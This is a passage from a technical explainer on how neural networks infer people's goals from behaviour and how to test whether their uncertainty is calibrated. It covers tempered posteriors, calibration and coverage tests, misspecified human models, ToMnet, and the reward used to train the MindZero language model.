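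Mikulik and colleagues say that their result depends on the network being able to represent the best strategy and on training converging to it. They tested the first condition by replacing the LSTM with networks that saw only the last few steps, and performance fell sharply when the window was short. On the second, they found that the networks learned different parts of an episode at different times in training, so a partly trained network can be close to Bayesian at some points in an episode and far from it at others. The prediction networks trained for 10 million steps on episodes that required tracking only a few numbers. Either condition is much harder to establish for a network that watches people, because there is usually no exact Bayesian agent to compare it with.

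The cases also have to come from the training distribution, because the network learns its prior from how often each goal occurs in training. If goal A is much rarer among real walkers than among the training walkers, even a perfectly trained network will give it too much probability.

### Unknown goals and random actions

A forecast of one action combines goal uncertainty with action noise, so a network can forecast actions perfectly without showing how uncertain it is about the goal. Goal uncertainty is ignorance about what the person wants, which more evidence can remove. Action noise is variation in what the person does that remains even when the goal is known.

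Suppose a network predicts that a guest will choose tea or coffee with probability 0.5 each. This forecast is right for a guest who is known to be indifferent and picks at random each time, and also for a guest who always drinks the same thing, if we don't yet know which. Asking the second guest what they would like lets us predict their later choices, but the indifferent guest's answer doesn't improve our forecast of their next drink.

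Forecasts of two choices together distinguish these cases:

| | Tea, tea | Tea, coffee | Coffee, tea | Coffee, coffee | Same both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be indifferent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One fixed but unknown preference | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coin tasks of Mikulik and colleagues have the same ambiguity in a milder form. The Bayesian agent keeps a count for heads and a count for tails, and its forecast depends only on their ratio. If both counts start at 1, it forecasts heads with probability 0.5 both before any flips and after ten heads and ten tails. One more head raises the forecast to 0.67 in the first case but only to 0.52 in the second.

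The difference can be hard to see when people are erratic. Before the walker has taken any steps, the probability that the first two steps go the same way is 5/9, or 0.56, compared with 0.50 for someone wandering at random. The difference is clearer over longer sequences, since the probability that ten steps all go the same way is 1.7% for the walker and 0.2% for the wanderer.

A network that predicts a sequence one action at a time does contain these joint forecasts. An engineer can add the guest's choice of tea to the input and see how much the next forecast changes. If the forecast jumps to 1, the uncertainty was about the guest's goal, and if it stays at 0.5, the uncertainty came from noise in the guest's choices. But the network must have been trained on sequences in which the same person acts repeatedly, because isolated choices don't show how one choice bears on the next.

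A network can make correct joint forecasts of actions and still not provide a usable belief about goals. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation give identical forecasts, so learning to predict actions can't teach the network to tell them apart, even though they may call for very different help in a new situation. An assistant that needs a belief about goals must either extract it from forecasts of many actions or use a network trained to report goals directly.

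### Changing the weight of the prior

Splitting the joint probability $p(x,g)$ in the ELBO into the prior $p(g)$ and the probability of the behaviour given the goal, $p(x\mid g)$, gives

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\sum_g q(g)\ln p(x\mid g)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(g))$$

The sum rewards goals that explain the behaviour, and the divergence is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Engineers sometimes multiply this penalty by a weight $\lambda$. Dividing the whole objective by $\lambda$ does not change which belief is best, and it turns the objective into an ordinary ELBO in which $p(x\mid g)$ is raised to the power $1/\lambda$. The best belief is therefore

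$$q(g)\propto p(g)\,p(x\mid g)^{1/\lambda}$$

Researchers call this a tempered posterior, which treats every observation as if it had occurred $1/\lambda$ times. After two steps towards A, the walker network's optimum is 0.80 when $\lambda=1$, 0.67 when $\lambda=2$, and 0.97 when $\lambda=0.4$. So the overconfident report of 0.97 could come from a network that has reached the optimum of its training objective. When all goals are equally likely beforehand, tempering also leaves their ranking by probability unchanged, so a test of whether the network picks the right goal would not detect it.

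Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, prove the same result and use a strongly tempered belief in practice. Their system estimates how likely a language model's partial solution is to end in a correct answer. Twenty small networks, called reward heads, each make an estimate, and a belief network sets the weight given to each head. The belief network's training evidence is the number of successes in 16 attempts to complete the solution.

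They set $\lambda$ to 0.05, which raises the likelihood to the 20th power, as if there had been 320 attempts instead of 16. Suppose there are only two heads, one estimating a success rate of 0.5 and the other 0.6, and 8 of the 16 attempts succeed. The exact posterior for the first head would be 0.58, but the tempered belief would be above 0.99.

Qiao and colleagues chose this weight by how well the system picked the best of 16 answers. They tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but not 1, the value that gives the exact posterior. Average accuracy was 56.50% at 0.05 and 56.48% at 0.01, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. Their full method, which also shifts weight towards heads with lower estimates, reduced the average calibration error of the final estimates from 0.257 to 0.186 compared with a standard model. This is good evidence that the combined estimate improved,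 but not that the belief over heads is accurate, since a weighted average can be accurate even when the weights are much too concentrated.

A weight other than 1 can be the right choice if the human model treats the evidence as stronger or weaker than it is. With $\lambda=10$, ten mornings count as one, which is reasonable for someone who walks the same way every morning out of habit but would leave the assistant much too unsure about someone who decides afresh each morning.

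### When the network ignores the goal

A different failure can occur when the human model is itself a network that learns during training. Suppose this network predicts each step from the person's earlier steps and a variable meant to represent the goal. It can learn to count the earlier steps and forecast a third step towards A with probability 0.60 without using the goal variable. The observer network then learns to output the prior whatever the person does, which is called posterior collapse.

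The ELBO does not penalise collapse. Wu and colleagues show that, when both networks learn together, maximising the average ELBO amounts to minimising the sum of two divergences, one between the model's predictions and the data, and one between the observer network's belief and the model's exact posterior. Here the predictions are perfect, so the first divergence is zero. The second is also zero, because the goal variable has no effect on behaviour, so its exact posterior is the prior, which is what the network reports. The approximation gap and the amortization gap are zero too, yet an assistant would learn nothing from the reported belief.

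The weight $\lambda$ affects how likely this is. At $\lambda=1$, a model that uses the goal variable can at best match one that ignores it, if the earlier steps alone allow equally good predictions. Above 1, ignoring the variable is strictly better, because the penalty for any belief that differs from the prior is larger than the resulting improvement in prediction. Below 1, using the variable can raise the objective, but the resulting beliefs are overconfident for the reasons above.

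An engineer can detect collapse by checking whether the reported belief changes with the person's behaviour. Letting earlier steps in the human model affect later ones only through the goal prevents this kind of collapse, because the model must then use the goal to carry information from one step to the next.

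## How can we test whether the uncertainty is right?

A tester can spot a collapsed network because its belief never changes, but a network that reports 0.97 when it should report 0.80 looks normal. Finding that error requires something to compare the belief with.

The strictest test is to compare the inferred posterior with the exact posterior for the same behaviour, because this shows the size and direction of the error in every case. Mikulik and colleagues could do this for coins and levers, and Bajgar and colleagues for small grid worlds. But the exact posterior is unavailable for almost any realistic simulator, as Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide to inference networks trained on simulated data.

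Testers therefore usually compare beliefs with the truth, which they know in a simulation because the program draws each person's goal. A single case proves little, because a walker going to B might happen to take two steps towards A. The exact posterior would then give A a probability of 0.80 and look worse than a broken network that always reports 0.5. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to argue that a test has to draw many true values from the prior.

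### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies. For the walker, this means that for every value $v$, a fraction $v$ of the people for whom the network reports $v$ are going to A:

$$P(\text{goal}=A\mid q(A)=v)=v$$

To measure how far a network is from this, the tester simulates many people, records the probability that the network gives to A for each, and sorts the people into bins with similar probabilities. In each bin $b$, the tester compares the average reported probability $\bar q_b$ with the fraction $f_b$ of people who were going to A. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the difference, weighted by the number of people $n_b$ in each bin:

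$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|f_b-\bar q_b|$$

If we observe 900 walkers for two steps each, we expect 250 to take both steps towards A, 250 to take both towards B, and 400 to take one step each way. The correct probabilities that A is the goal are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50 for these three groups. A network that outputs 0.97, 0.03 and 0.50 is off by 0.17 for the 500 walkers who took both steps in the same direction, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.17 × 500/900 ≈ 0.094.

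A network that always reports 0.5 puts every walker in one bin. Half of them are going to A, so its ECE is zero, although it has learned nothing from their steps. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, recommend also measuring information gain, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability given to the true goal and its prior probability.

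| Network's reports after two steps | ECE | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior: 0.80, 0.50 or 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Always 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident: 0.97, 0.50 or 0.03 | 0.094 | −0.02 |

The overconfident network picks the more likely goal as often as the exact posterior does, yet its information gain is slightly lower than that of a network that ignores behaviour. We know that 0.11 is the best possible gain only because we can compute the exact posterior here. In a realistic problem, a tester could see that a network's gain is positive but not how far it is below the best possible gain.

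### Coverage

Prices and rewards are continuous, so a tester can check credible regions instead of sorting probabilities into bins. A 90% credible region is a set of values to which the network gives a total probability of 90%. Many sets qualify, and testers usually take the smallest, called the highest posterior density region. For the shopper who put back a mid-priced bottle, the exact posterior's 90% region is two separate intervals, one around −3 and one around 3, and leaves out the rejected price.

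To estimate coverage, the tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates the behaviour, runs the network on it, and checks whether the true value is inside the 90% region. Over many repetitions, it should be inside 90% of the time. The tester then repeats this at other levels. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) proves that a calibrated network has the right coverage at every level.

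If we could test only on shoppers who behave like this one, the two Gaussian beliefs from the wine example would give these results:

| Network's belief | Coverage of its 50% region | Coverage of its 90% region |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, two peaks | 50% | 90% |
| Upper peak only | 25% | 45% |
| One wide Gaussian over both peaks | 19% | 99% |

The wide Gaussian is too cautious at the 90% level. It is badly overconfident at the 50% level because its 50% region is centred on the price the shopper rejected. A tester who checks only one level can therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

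*Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) defines a calibration error, which is the absolute difference between claimed and actual coverage, averaged across levels. It also defines a conservativeness error, which counts only the levels where actual coverage is lower than claimed. For the two levels in the table, the wide Gaussian has a calibration error of 0.20 and a conservativeness error of 0.15.

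Hermans and colleagues call a network conservative if its regions cover the truth at least as often as claimed. They argue that scientists should prefer regions that are too large to ones that are too small, because a region that is too large fails to rule out a wrong value, while one that is too small can rule out the right one. An assistant faces a similar choice between asking an unnecessary question and acting on a wrong guess.

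### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC), a method from Talts and colleagues, needs only samples from the network's belief. To test beliefs about price, the tester draws a true price from the prior, simulates a shopper who wants it, and draws, say, 99 prices from the network's belief about that shopper. The number of draws below the true price is its rank, from 0 to 99. The tester repeats this for many shoppers and plots a histogram of the ranks.

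If the beliefs are exact, the true price and the 99 samples come from the same distribution, so the true price is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. The histogram is then flat apart from chance variation. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated cases per bar, which means 2,000 shoppers for 100 bars, or fewer if the tester merges neighbouring ranks into wider bars.

The shape of the histogram can show what is wrong. If the beliefs are too narrow, the true price is often below or above nearly all the samples, so the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the true price is usually near the middle of the samples, so the histogram has a hump. If the samples are too high on average, low ranks become more common.

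For our shopper, a network that reports only the upper peak would get a rank of 0 about half the time. The wide Gaussian would produce two humps in the rank histogram, about one-sixth and five-sixths of the way along, which matches none of the standard shapes.

When a belief covers several quantities, such as the weights of a reward function, the tester makes a histogram for each. The histograms can all be flat even if the network is wrong about how the quantities are related. Deistler and colleagues note that coverage of the joint region can reveal this error, but not which quantity is responsible.

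### Errors that cancel out

Suppose nine in ten walkers are regulars, who step towards their goal two-thirds of the time, and one in ten is a visitor who doesn't know the building and steps either way at random. Visitors wear a badge, which is included in the network's input, but the trained network doesn't use it. After two steps towards A, the network therefore gives a probability of 0.77 that the goal is A, whether or not the walker wears a badge.

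Of all the people who take these two steps, 77% are going to A, so the network is calibrated overall. But the figure is 80% for regulars and 50% for visitors, so the network is slightly underconfident about the regulars, who are nine people in ten, and very overconfident about the visitors. SBC and ordinary coverage checks can miss this because they are global tests, which average over all cases.

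The tester could find the error by testing visitors separately, but would first have to suspect that visitors are different. A local test instead looks for errors at particular observations. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2021) describes a local coverage test that uses the probability the network assigns to values below the true one. If the network's belief is exact, this probability is below 0.3 in 30% of cases, whatever the person's behaviour.

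For each simulated person, the tester records whether the probability the network gives to reward values below the true one is less than 0.3, then trains a second model to predict this from the behaviour. The correct percentage is 30% for every kind of behaviour, so if the second model predicts 50% for some kind, the network's belief is wrong there. The test statistic for an observation is the squared difference between the predicted and correct percentages, averaged over several thresholds. To estimate how large it would be by chance, the tester replaces the network's probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1 and retrains the second model many times. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) describes this procedure.

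Local tests usually need many more simulations, and the second model can be wrong, as Deistler and colleagues warn. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* recommends running a global test first, then local tests if it fails. This order can miss errors that cancel out in the global test.

The tester also has to group people by something in the network's input. Among walkers who are going to B, the exact posterior after one step gives A an average probability of 0.44, although none of them is going there. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value, so this result is not an error. If the visitors had no badge, 0.77 would be the exact posterior for them too.

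### How networks do on these tests

Hermans and colleagues tested seven algorithms on seven problems, including particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, and the masses of merging black holes. One of the two amortized algorithms, neural posterior estimation, trains a network with the log score, the same score used to train the walker network. The other, neural ratio estimation, trains a classifier to predict whether a set of data was simulated from a given parameter value, and computes the posterior from the classifier's output.

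Three of the others were sequential methods, which also use neural networks but concentrate their simulations on a single observation. The last two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the parameter values whose simulated data resemble the observed data.

The researchers trained on 1,024 to 131,072 simulations and checked coverage at levels from 5% to 95%. For each number of simulations, they trained five amortized networks and tested them on at least 5,000 new cases. They tested the other algorithms on 300 cases each, because every case required a new round of inference.

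Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee its removal. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others. Testing them also took much less computation, about 200 days of processor time on average for the shared problems, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized method.

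Networks trained with the log score can be overconfident because the exact posterior scores best only on average over all possible cases, and training uses a limited sample of them. A particular long walk may occur only once among the simulated walkers, and the network then gets the best score on it by giving probability 1 to the goal that walker had. A flexible network can learn to do this and then give too much probability to one goal for new walkers.

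Hermans and colleagues also averaged the beliefs of five networks trained separately on the same simulations. This ensemble consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, but it could still be overconfident. Averaging widens the belief where the networks' beliefs differ. If each network's belief about a price has a standard deviation of 1, and the means of those beliefs also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged belief has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all the networks share. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations, called bagging, did not always raise coverage, possibly because each network then had fewer distinct simulations to learn from.

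These problems had at most three parameters to infer, and none involved a person's goals. Recent results from the same field are similar. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) still describes overconfidence as common when simulations are limited, and proposes a training objective that reduces it. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) tests networks trained on 30,000 simulations, using 1,000 new cases per problem. Coverage was close to the claimed level on most problems but clearly too low on one where the network also had to model 92 irrelevant noise values.

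*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) reports mild overconfidence on an oscillator model, based on 200 cases. With that few cases, the estimated coverage of a 90% region has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the test could easily fail to detect that the true coverage is only 87%. With 5,000 cases, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

### When the human model is wrong

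All these tests take their cases from the simulator, so they check the network against the human model, not people. If real walkers step towards their goal with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3, each step towards A should multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.

| Steps towards A | Exact posterior for A under the assumed model | Correct probability for real walkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
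| 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.983 |

A network that reports the exact posterior would pass every test on simulated walkers but be overconfident about real ones. The relative error grows as evidence accumulates. After five steps, people go to B about four times as often as the network predicts, and after ten steps about 17 times as often.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a wrong human model distorts the single reward that best explains the behaviour, not a posterior over rewards. Its negative result covers any problem with continuous actions. Whatever the assumed model and the observed actions, a person could behave as closely to the model as we like in every situation and the inferred reward could still be badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing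 the probabilities of exactly the observed actions, a pattern that is unlikely to occur naturally.

Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's real behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed human model, $\theta^*$ the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

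$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $c$ measures the strength of the concavity. A small error in the human model therefore causes at most a proportionally small squared error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues found this pattern with simulated people who overestimated their control or cared too much about immediate rewards. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then shifted the assumed model gradually from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model improved. The experiment tested only one series of models, which ended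 at the right one, so it doesn't show how wrong a realistic human model would be.

A small error in the estimate can make a posterior very overconfident. Suppose a wrong human model shifts the estimate of a reward weight by 0.1, and the posterior's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations. The 95% region then covers the true weight 92% of the time after 25 observations, 83% after 100 and 48% after 400. Coverage falls because more observations narrow the posterior but do not remove the shift.

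### Behaviour unlike the training data

Real behaviour can also make the network's posterior differ from the exact posterior under its own human model. Deistler and colleagues warn that a network can behave erratically on unfamiliar input and often produces spurious posteriors, so we can't count on it to report high uncertainty.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, tested this with a standard model of how people choose between two options, which has five parameters, including the speed at which evidence accumulates. They simulated 100 data sets of reaction times, then made 10% of the observations unusually fast, as if the person had guessed, or unusually slow, as if the person's mind had wandered. The network's posteriors were almost the same as those from MCMC before these changes but differed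 considerably after them. MCMC used the same wrong model, so the difference is an additional error in the network's posteriors, beyond the error caused by the model.

Their detection method uses the part of the network that compresses each data set into a few summary numbers. An extra term in the training objective makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. After training, the tester compares the summaries of real and simulated data using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when two distributions are the same. To set the alarm threshold, the tester repeatedly simulates as many new data sets as there are real ones and sees how large the distance gets by chance.

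The size of the summary affects what the method detects. In a problem where the network had to infer two averages, a two-number summary let the method detect a wrong prior but not the wrong kind or amount of noise. With a four-number summary, it detected all of these, but the network's estimates were less accurate on the unusual data. Schmitt and colleagues measured this error from the centre of the posterior, so the result doesn't show whether the posterior's width was right.

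The test also has little power when there are few real data sets, although five were enough in a model of COVID-19 outbreaks. An assistant that has just met someone has only one data set. Deistler and colleagues suggest simpler checks that engineers can run even before training the inference network. For example, engineers can check whether the observation falls within the range of the simulated data, or train a separate model to estimate how probable the observation is.

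None of these checks can find every wrong human model, because the behaviour may look ordinary. For example, a single walker who steps towards the goal with probability 0.6 does nothing that the simulated walkers don't do. Over many walkers, the first two steps agree 52% of the time instead of 56%, but it takes about 800 walkers for that difference to reach two standard errors.

In an extreme case, a tester could discover that the beliefs are wrong only by learning where people were going. If people stepped away from their goal two-thirds of the time, and A and B were equally common goals, their walks would have exactly the same distribution as the simulated ones, but every belief that favoured A should favour B.

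### Testing on real people

People's true goals are seldom recorded, so testers use substitutes. They can assign the goal, as in Lunar Lander, where the game sets the position of the landing pad. They then know the right answer, but because they also chose how often each goal occurs, the test does not check whether the network's prior matches how often people have each goal in ordinary life. People may also pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own.

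Testers can also ask people what they want, or wait to see what they do. But people may describe their goals inaccurately or change their minds along the way, and an assistant that has started to help may have influenced where they end up. Testers can instead collect other people's ratings of the goal, as Baker and colleagues did, but the raters can be wrong too.

A tester who doesn't know the person's true goals can check predictions of the person's next actions instead. The tester draws goals from the network's belief, uses the human model to simulate what the person would do with those goals, and compares the simulated actions with the real ones. Deistler and colleagues caution that a belief that puts all its probability on the best-fitting value can pass this kind of check.

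The check is weak in the walker example because a belief of 0.97 for A, instead of 0.80, raises the predicted probability that the next step is towards A only from 0.60 to 0.66. If the human model is right, a tester would need about 300 walkers who had taken the same two steps for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the tester knew the walkers' goals, about 22 would be enough.

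## How close do networks that watch behaviour come to exact goal inference?

Three systems from 2018 to 2026 infer habits or goals from behaviour in simulated worlds, but not all of their designers compared the results with an exact posterior.

### The ToMnet on agents without goals

The ToMnet of Rabinowitz and colleagues consists of three networks that train together. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers. In the standard design, it adds these lists to get the character embedding, which describes the kind of agent. Because the embedding is a sum, it can also reflect the number of past episodes. The mental-state net similarly summarises the current episode so far. The prediction net combines both descriptions with the current situation and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will end up taking, and the places it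 will visit.

Training maximises the log score of these predictions, so in theory a perfectly trained ToMnet forecasts like a Bayesian. Rabinowitz and colleagues first checked this on agents that had no goals. Each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with the same fixed probabilities everywhere in its maze. They drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameter α sets how even the probabilities are. With α = 0.01 an agent almost always takes the same action, while with α = 3 it mixes all five.

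The researchers called a group of agents with the same value of α a species, and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. Each network received up to ten single actions by an agent and predicted that agent's first action in a new maze. This version had no mental-state net.

The exact forecast requires only counting, because α works like a number of imaginary earlier observations of each action. If an agent has taken an action $c$ times in $n$ observations, the probability that it takes that action next is

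$$\frac{\alpha+c}{5\alpha+n}$$

| Observations, all of the same action | Exact probability of a repeat, α = 0.01 | Exact probability of a repeat, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the ToMnet's probabilities for these three cases against the exact curves, and the two matched closely. They did not quantify the remaining gap.

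They also tested each network on species it had not trained on. Its errors followed those of an exact Bayesian with the training species as its prior, so they came from the prior and not from poor inference. After one action, an exact Bayesian who expects α = 0.01 gives a probability of 0.96 that the agent will repeat it, when the correct probability for the agent's species is 0.25. This adds 1.90 nats to the average error, measured as the KL divergence between the agent's true action probabilities and the forecast. The opposite mistake, expecting erratic agents and meeting a consistent one, adds only 1.18 nats. A network that learned from consistent people would therefore be badly overconfident about an erratic one, even if its inference were exact.

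Training on both species together reduces this problem, but the network then has to infer the species as well. The first action gives no evidence about the species, so if the two are equally common, the exact probability of a repeat is the average of 0.25 and 0.96, which is 0.61. If the agent repeats the action, the odds become 3.8 to 1 that it belongs to the consistent species, and the probability of a third repeat rises to 0.84. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that a ToMnet trained on the mixture adapted its forecasts to the species in this way.

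As in the coin tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, the exact answer depends on only a few counts, and the agents never plan. Inferring a goal is harder because the same action can be evidence for different goals in different places.

### The ToMnet on agents with goals

The next agents planned the best route through a maze to the one of four objects they wanted. Nearly all of an agent's reward usually came from a single object, and each step carried a small penalty. After observing one full episode, the ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that qualitatively matched what the agent did there. When the network received only single steps from past episodes, it assigned a higher probability to the agent's true next action as the number of steps grew.

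These results compare the predictions with the agents' behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not compute an exact posterior over the goals, although they could have with so few objects. The same comparison is missing from another of their experiments, in which they gave 20% of the agents such a high penalty per step that these generally went for the closest object. When an agent had made a long detour to an object, the ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object from anywhere in a new maze, but when an agent had taken the closest object, the ToMnet predicted that it would generally take a nearby one again.

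A rough exact calculation supports the direction of both predictions. Agents with low step costs prefer the closest object only by chance, in about one maze in four, while those with high step costs almost always take it. So if an agent takes the closest object, the probability that its steps are costly is

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.25}=0.5$$

If a different object is closest in the new maze, exact inference splits the probability about evenly between that object and the one the agent took before. But the researchers' maps mark only the most probable object at each location, so they would look the same whether the network gave the closest object a probability of 51% or 99%.

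The ToMnet also had to predict the behaviour of agents that were themselves trained neural networks, some of which could see only part of the maze. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, the agent carried on as if nothing had changed. The ToMnet learned that distant swaps affect an agent less than close ones, but it did not learn a sharp limit to what the agent could see. It still gave some probability to the agent reacting immediately to swaps it could not have seen.

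### Beliefs about an agent's character

For some of these agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the character embedding with a Gaussian belief over eight numbers. They penalized the belief for moving away from a standard Gaussian prior, and raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.01 during training.

The resulting beliefs were easy to interpret. Two of the eight numbers represented the agent's species, two represented its preferred object, and the beliefs about the other four stayed at the prior. For agents that could not see the maze at all, the belief about the preferred object also stayed at the prior, which is correct because such an agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its preference.

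However, the widths of these Gaussians are not a reliable measure of uncertainty. Suppose we trained a network on the walker example with the same weight, gave it one step towards A, and scored its belief by how well it predicted the next step. On average, that next step provides one-ninth of a step's worth of evidence for A. A weight of 0.01 multiplies this by 100, to about 11 steps, so the best belief under this objective gives A a probability of 0.9995, while the exact posterior gives it 0.67. The ToMnet's error may be a different size, because its prediction net learns alongside its character net, but the exact posterior is not the optimum of its objective either.

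Exchanging the agents' embeddings shows that the predictions depend heavily on the description of character. On agents that were not in the training set, the log loss for the next action was 0.73 with the character and mental-state nets and 1.12 without them. Giving the prediction net another agent's embedding raised the loss to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability. A Bayesian with the wrong agent's history would also do badly, so this is not a sign of miscalibration, but it does mean that a confident, wrong description of a person can be worse than none.

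### Proposing goals with a network and checking them with a planner

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) used a network for only part of the inference. In its first simulated world, Construction, Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. After every step, an observer judges whether Bob is helping or hindering, which requires inferring what Bob believes Alice wants. With ten blocks, there are 45 possible goals for Alice and two for Bob, so exact inference has to consider 90 hypotheses.

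Jha and colleagues trained a network on simulated cases to propose a few likely goals for Alice, using the forward KL divergence from the exact posterior as the training objective. A planner then calculates how well each proposed goal explains the actions. The program multiplies this score by the goal's prior probability and divides by the probability with which the network proposed the goal, so that a goal does not gain weight merely because the network is likely to propose it. The planner therefore largely determines how probable the proposed goals are.

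In the second world, Driving, three simulated cars meet at an intersection. Each driver wants to go straight, turn left or turn right, and cannot see all the other cars. The task is to predict a driver's next action, such as honking at a driver who seems unaware of a nearby car. The researchers tested the method on 100 episodes in each world.

| | Construction | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the observer | Is Bob helping or hindering? | What will the driver do next? |
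| Hypotheses in exact inference | 90 | 72 |
| Hypotheses needed for comparable accuracy | 6 | 9 |
| Share of all hypotheses | 6.7% | 12.5% |

These savings are in the number of hypotheses, not in running time, and the program repeats its sampling at every step of an episode. They are still large, and they depended on the network, because accuracy was much lower when the program proposed goals at random. The network helped even though, on its own, it identified Alice's goal in Construction only about 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing.

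The baseline ToMnet that Jha and colleagues trained did much worse in both worlds. In Driving, its accuracy fell sharply as the cars approached each other, and it never correctly predicted that a driver would honk. It had to learn the whole inference from examples, without a planner to check its answers.

Jha and colleagues also claim that their method estimates its uncertainty. Their main evidence is the KL divergence between the method's belief and the exact posterior. In Construction, accuracy stayed about the same beyond 6 hypotheses, but the divergence kept falling as the method considered more. Getting the probabilities right therefore took more computation than picking the right answer. They suggest that the additional hypotheses include alternatives that explain the behaviour equally well, which should lower the method's confidence.

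They also describe an episode in which Bob picks up a block that Alice needs. He could be bringing it to her or taking it away, and the method's uncertainty rose at that point. It fell as Bob's later moves made it clear that he was hindering her. One episode can't show that the probabilities were right, but the divergence from exact inference covers the whole test set.

The comparison favours the method in that the simulated agents chose their actions with the same kind of planner that the inference assumes, so the human model was right by construction. In one test the researchers broke this match by making one of the three drivers inattentive. When the program considered 25% of the hypotheses, its accuracy fell slightly even though its belief moved closer to exact inference. If the exact inference still assumed attentive drivers, as the training simulations did, a belief closer to it was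 not necessarily closer to the truth.

### What MindZero's reward teaches

Given observed actions $a$, the MindZero language model lists $N$ possible goals $m_1,\dots,m_N$ with probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one. Zhang and colleagues train it with the reward

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\ln\big[P(a\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\ln q_i$$

The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, the bonus for keeping them spread out.

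For a fixed list, we can work out which probabilities earn the most reward. Let $w_i=P(a\mid m_i)\,P(m_i)$, the likelihood times the prior, and let $W$ be the sum of the $w_i$ over the list. Then

$$R=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{w_i}{q_i}=\ln W-\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q\,\Big\|\,\frac{w}{W}\right)$$

The divergence is zero only when $q_i=w_i/W$. The best probabilities are therefore those Bayes' rule gives if the listed goals are treated as the only possible ones. A goal the model never lists gets probability zero, however likely it is.

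If the listed goals have a combined exact posterior probability of 0.8, the reward trains the model to report each at 1.25 times its exact probability. The inflation is much larger when the evidence is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' GridWorld, a simulated person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, which gives 28 possible pairs, and the model lists only two. Before the person moves, each pair has an exact probability of 1/28, or 3.6%. The reward-maximising list gives 50% to each of two pairs, and the true goal is missing from it 26 times out of 28. The inflation shrinks as the person's movements rule out other pairs.

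The GridWorld helper chooses actions by their average value over the listed goals, weighted by the reported probabilities, so preparing for a goal that isn't on the list adds nothing to an action's value.

### Counting the same goal twice

The reward adds up the entries in the list, whether or not they are different goals, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe a step that merges duplicates. Suppose a model with this reward lists two entries for the walker who has taken two steps towards A. The list "A, B" gets its highest reward with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, and that reward is −1.28, the log probability of the behaviour. The list "A, A" gets its highest reward, −0.81, with 0.5 on each entry. The model would therefore get a higher reward for leaving out B, and its total belief in A would be 1.

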